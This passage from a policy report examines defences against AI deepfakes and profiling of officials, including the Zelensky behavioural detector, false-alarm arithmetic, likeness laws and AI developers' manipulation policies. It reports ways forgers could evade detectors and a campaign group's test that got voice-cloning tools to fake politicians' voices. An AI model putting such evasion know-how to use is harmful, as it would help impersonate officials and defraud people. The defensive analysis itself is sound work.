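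*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a more recent test by Chandra and colleagues, also found that detectors do much worse in ordinary use than in the laboratory. It collected material that people had shared online in 2024. The leading free detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match trained human analysts. Phone compression makes detection even harder.

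Detectors cost little to run on a recorded video, so they are useful to newsrooms and police. But an office may take the lack of a warning as proof that a caller is genuine. A forger can also run the same commercial detector first and send only the versions that pass.

### Detectors that learn one person's habits

A different kind of detector learns how one person moves and speaks, and flags anything that doesn't fit. Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues took this approach in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019). Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. If a performer's movements drive the face in a fake video of Obama, the face will show the performer's habits.

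Boháček and Farid extended the method for Zelensky, using 506 minutes of real video from speeches, press briefings, interviews and messages from a bunker. The detector works in three steps:

1. Software takes 40 measurements throughout each ten-second segment. Twenty describe the face and head, 12 give the positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and eight describe the sound of the voice.
2. It calculates how strongly each measurement rises and falls with every other one. Forty measurements make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs.
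3. A classifier learns what these 780 numbers look like in real segments and rejects segments that fall too far outside that pattern. It doesn't need any fakes to learn from.

Zelensky's most distinctive habit is to gesture with his left arm and let the right one hang, so his right elbow and shoulder move together as he sways. His smile is also slightly lopsided, with the right side of his mouth turning up and the left side down. But no single habit reveals a fake. Sets of ten randomly chosen pairs typically identified only 2.4% of the fakes and other people correctly. The detector needed about 400 pairs to reach 99.5%, so an impostor who copied only the smile would gain very little.

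The table shows how much the result depends on the visual and audio information available to the detector. Boháček and Farid set the detector to accept 99.9% of real segments, then counted how many of the other segments it rejected. A lip-sync fake is real footage with a new voice and an altered mouth.

| What the detector used | Seven other leaders | Lip-sync fakes | The 2022 surrender video |
|---|---|---|---|
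| Face | 90.3% | 12.3% | 75.3% |
| Gestures | 52.2% | 1.0% | 18.3% |
| Voice | 20.9% | 6.7% | 93.0% |
| Face and voice | 99.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Face and gestures | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A detector that watches only the face misses nearly all lip-sync fakes, because they keep most of the real person's movements. *Watch Those Words* (2021) had already pointed out this weakness in earlier person-specific detectors, and proposed learning how a person moves when saying particular words. Combining face, gestures and voice works for a similar reason, since a forger who changes the mouth and voice breaks their usual links with the hands and head. Of the 780 pairs, 496 are links of this kind.

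The Zelensky detector also did far better than the winner of the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Boháček and Farid report in an earlier version of their paper, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), that the winner caught 13.3% of the lip-sync fakes and 1.7% of the surrender video. They acknowledge that the comparison is partly unfair because their detector had to protect only one person.

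### How far to trust the perfect score

The 100% score is based on very few fakes. Boháček and Farid tested three lip-sync videos that a company made for them, plus the surrender video, about three minutes in all. Most of the other material used different people, such as Angela Merkel, as stand-ins for impostors, and they are easier to tell from Zelensky than an actor who has studied him would be.

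The reported false-alarm rate is also probably too low. The segments overlapped, with a new one starting about five times a second, and the researchers split them randomly between training and testing. Nearly every real test segment therefore shared more than nine of its ten seconds with a training segment, which is a form of leakage. A new speech in an unfamiliar room could set off many more false alarms, especially since people's habits vary with the setting, as Boháček and Farid note.

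Better imitation of behaviour would probably defeat the detector eventually. In 2022 Boháček and Farid expected the combination of face and gestures to remain reliable for "at least a few years", arguing that video generators did not model these habits and made only one frame or a few at a time. The second reason is now weaker because generators available from 2025 produce several seconds of picture and sound together. A forger could train one on the same public footage and reward it for matching the 780 numbers. Boháček and Farid kept their trained detector private because a forger could use it to check how realistic a fake was.

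A model that predicts a minister's opinions wouldn't help a forger fool this detector, because the detector doesn't analyze what the speaker says. But a forger may be able to reuse real footage instead of imitating the person's movements. Boháček and Farid list the 2022 calls to European mayors as deepfakes of Vitali Klitschko, although the images in the call to Berlin appear to have been recut from a real interview. A detector would have found Klitschko's own gestures in that footage, so only their mismatch with the voice could have exposed the caller.

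Most people can't use this protection because training the detector for one person takes at least eight hours of video. That much is easy to find for a president but usually impossible for a private secretary or a company's head of finance. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020) describes an alternative that doesn't require a separate model for each person. It checks whether a face and its movements both match the same person in a set of reference videos. This can catch a face swap, which combines the target's face with someone else's movements, but it still requires some genuine video of the target.

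### How many alarms are false?

Suppose a news agency screens 100,000 clips of a president every month, and 20 of them are fake. The detector catches all 20. The share of its alarms that are correct is

fakes caught ÷ (fakes caught + real clips flagged).

The table uses the three settings that Boháček and Farid tested, in which the detector wrongly flags 5%, 1% or 0.1% of real material.

| Real clips wrongly flagged | False alarms | Fakes caught | Alarms that are correct |
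|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,999 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 | 17% |

Even if a detector at its strictest setting caught every fake, five out of six alarms would be false. Real detectors miss some fakes, so the share of false alarms is even higher.

False alarms also accumulate over long calls, because the published rates apply to ten-second segments and a half-hour call has 180 of them. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of segments would raise at least one false alarm in 16.5% of genuine calls (1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰), and one that wrongly flags 1% would raise at least one in 84% of them. The office could wait for several alarms before acting, but a short fake might then get through.

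A false alarm matters less if it only leads to a phone call. At three minutes per call, checking the 120 alarms at the strictest setting would take six hours a month, while the 5,019 alarms at the loosest would take about 250 hours.

The office can also screen only the riskier messages. Suppose it runs the detector on 1,000 requests for money or documents from unfamiliar numbers, and 50 are fake. If the detector catches all 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 84% of its alarms will be correct. With so few requests, though, the office could call everyone back instead.

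### Reducing what a profiler can learn

Limits on personal data aim to keep profilers from getting material to analyse. A 2024 American law bars data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies they control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 gives officials extra protection by covering sensitive data that a seller markets as relating to government employees, however few people the data concerns.

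These rules could keep a minister's location history or a secretary's debts out of a foreign profile. No public evidence shows how much the rules have reduced the trade in such data, and a buyer in a third country might resell it. The rules also don't cover Wikidata and public posts, the sources GoLaxy used most for its personal profiles. The household records it held on Taiwan came from closed sources, so a ban on open sale might not have stopped GoLaxy from getting them either.

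Rewriting a text before posting it can remove clues about the writer. One model guesses the writer's age, job or city, another rewrites the passages that revealed it, and the two repeat this until the guesses fail. "My daughter passed her driving test, so no more waiting for the number 10 tram" might become "Someone in my family can drive now." This makes the post less interesting. The writer's style may also survive, which could be enough for a recent model to name the author. Rewriting a post after it is published doesn't change copies that others have already made.

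An office can profile its own people to find out what outsiders could still infer about them. It could give a model everything public about a private secretary, ask what it can infer, and then delete old posts, change routines or warn the secretary which facts an impostor might use. This is cheap and produces specific warnings. General training has a poor record, at least against phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 hospital employees for eight months and found that training reduced the rate at which they fell for simulated attacks by only 1.7%.

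### Decisions that are harder to steer

An office can also protect itself against tailored influence by changing how it makes decisions. Staff could summarize every letter about a bill on one page under the same headings, which would remove most of the wording chosen to suit the minister. Committee members could write down their views before discussing them, so that one persuaded member is less likely to sway the others. A public record of meetings with lobbyists would help outsiders notice if one company had approached every undecided member.

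No experiment seems to have tested these procedures against messages that AI tailored to an official, so the case for them rests on how they work. They offer little protection against a lobbyist who tailors the request itself. If the lobbyist adds an exemption for dairy farmers to win a senator's vote, a neutral summary will still mention the exemption. The procedures also slow decisions down, so offices tend to drop them in emergencies. If an AI system writes the summaries, anyone who can influence that system can influence every reader.

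### Why public office limits these protections

An ordinary person who fears profiling can close an account and say less, but a minister has to explain her policies, answer questions in parliament and let voters see how she voted. Hiding that record from a foreign profiler would also hide it from the people entitled to judge her. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives political opinions special protection, but it also makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves.

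She must also take calls from people she barely knows, including foreign ministers who would resent being asked for a password. A strict list of approved contacts would keep out some impostors, but it would also keep out constituents, whistleblowers and small charities, while well-connected lobbyists would already be on it.

Officials can keep some information private without making it harder for voters to hold them to account. Nobody needs a judge's home address to assess her rulings, and a 2022 American law lets federal judges have such details removed from many websites. Private drafts, family members' accounts, travel plans and direct phone numbers also do little to help voters judge an official, but they are especially useful to an impostor. An office with limited time should protect these first and accept that others will analyse its officials' public speeches.

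### Labels and likeness laws

The European Union's AI Act instead requires some AI content to be labelled as such. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, while the rules for high-risk systems moved to December 2027. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), companies whose systems generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

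Marks of this kind could help a platform find deepfakes that people made with mainstream tools. They won't stop a gang that uses a free model that doesn't add marks, or that removes the marks afterwards. The act also requires many of those who publish deepfakes to label them, but labelling a fake minister would defeat a fraudster's purpose.

Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin’ to Me?* notes that the same duties cover emotion recognition, which is more relevant to profiling. A company that used software to read a minister's emotions from her face during a meeting would normally have to tell her, but a foreign intelligence service would not.

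Denmark wants to give people a right over their own likeness. A broad political agreement in June 2025 led to a bill in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The law's planned start date moved from 31 March 2026, in an early draft published by Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, to 1 July in a later draft. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) reports that the October bill still needed parliament's approval, and that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect around the turn of the year.

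The bill would make it illegal to share a realistic digital imitation of someone without their consent. The early draft protects everyone, including foreign citizens, so a foreign minister could use it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says that protection would last 50 years after death, and that people would enforce it through the EU's existing system for removing illegal content from platforms.

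The bill would still allow satire and criticism of the powerful. But according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026), that exception would not protect misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Courts would have to decide whether a fake video of a finance minister announcing a bank's collapse was satire. The bill concerns published material, so it would help with a fake speech on social media, but probably not with a private call to one banker.

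Cyprus has moved faster. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* reports that its parliament created a comparable right in March 2026.

US law has long made it a crime to impersonate a federal official to obtain money or documents, punishable by up to three years in prison, whether or not the impostor uses AI. The NO FAKES Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, with exceptions for news and satire. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced that November, would raise penalties for fraud committed with AI and specifically target impersonation of federal officials. Neither bill had passed by the end of 2025.

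Higher penalties matter only for people the authorities can find. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice. Steve Kramer, the American political consultant responsible, admitted what he had done, and regulators fined him $6 million. Investigators in the Fideuram case have one name, which may be false.

### What AI developers forbid

Developers can act earlier than courts, by testing a model's capabilities before release and by refusing requests. The main companies differ in how they treat harmful manipulation. The table compares their approaches with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

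| Organisation or code | How it treats manipulation |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Since September 2025, its safety framework has included a danger threshold for models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI | Removed persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks in April 2025, and relies on rules for users and action against misuse |
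| Anthropic | Its usage policy bans deceptive impersonation and covert influence campaigns, but the 2025 versions of its safety framework set no threshold for persuasion |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Lists harmful manipulation among four major risks that companies must assess |

Capability thresholds and usage rules fail in different ways. A threshold prompts a company to test its model before anyone can misuse it, but the test may be designed to detect large effects on many people and miss a modest effect on one central banker. A usage rule also covers misuse aimed at that central banker, but the company can enforce it only if it notices the misuse. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bans using its services for lobbying, for instance, but a lobbyist's request to improve a letter about steel tariffs looks much like a student's.

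The EU code comes closest to addressing officials' concerns, because its definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to target high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Under the code, OpenAI therefore has to assess a risk that it no longer tracks in its own framework.

Models often imitate named officials when asked, as the simulations of Supreme Court justices and Federal Reserve officials show. A company that banned all such requests would also stop lawyers from rehearsing arguments and students from staging a debate. Profiling is also hard to refuse, because each step, such as summarising a speech, can look harmless.

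Voice-cloning companies can more easily decide what to refuse, since few people need an exact copy of a president's voice. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make six popular tools produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians. *Attack of the Voice Clones* reports that the tools produced a convincing clip in 80% of 240 attempts. One company, ElevenLabs, blocked cloning of the American and British politicians' voices but not the other European ones. This shows that companies can block specific voices, but that a block protects only the people on the list. The tools have changed since then, and some companies now ask for proof of consent. Someone who is refused can still download a free voice-cloning model and run it on their own computer, where no company will see the request.
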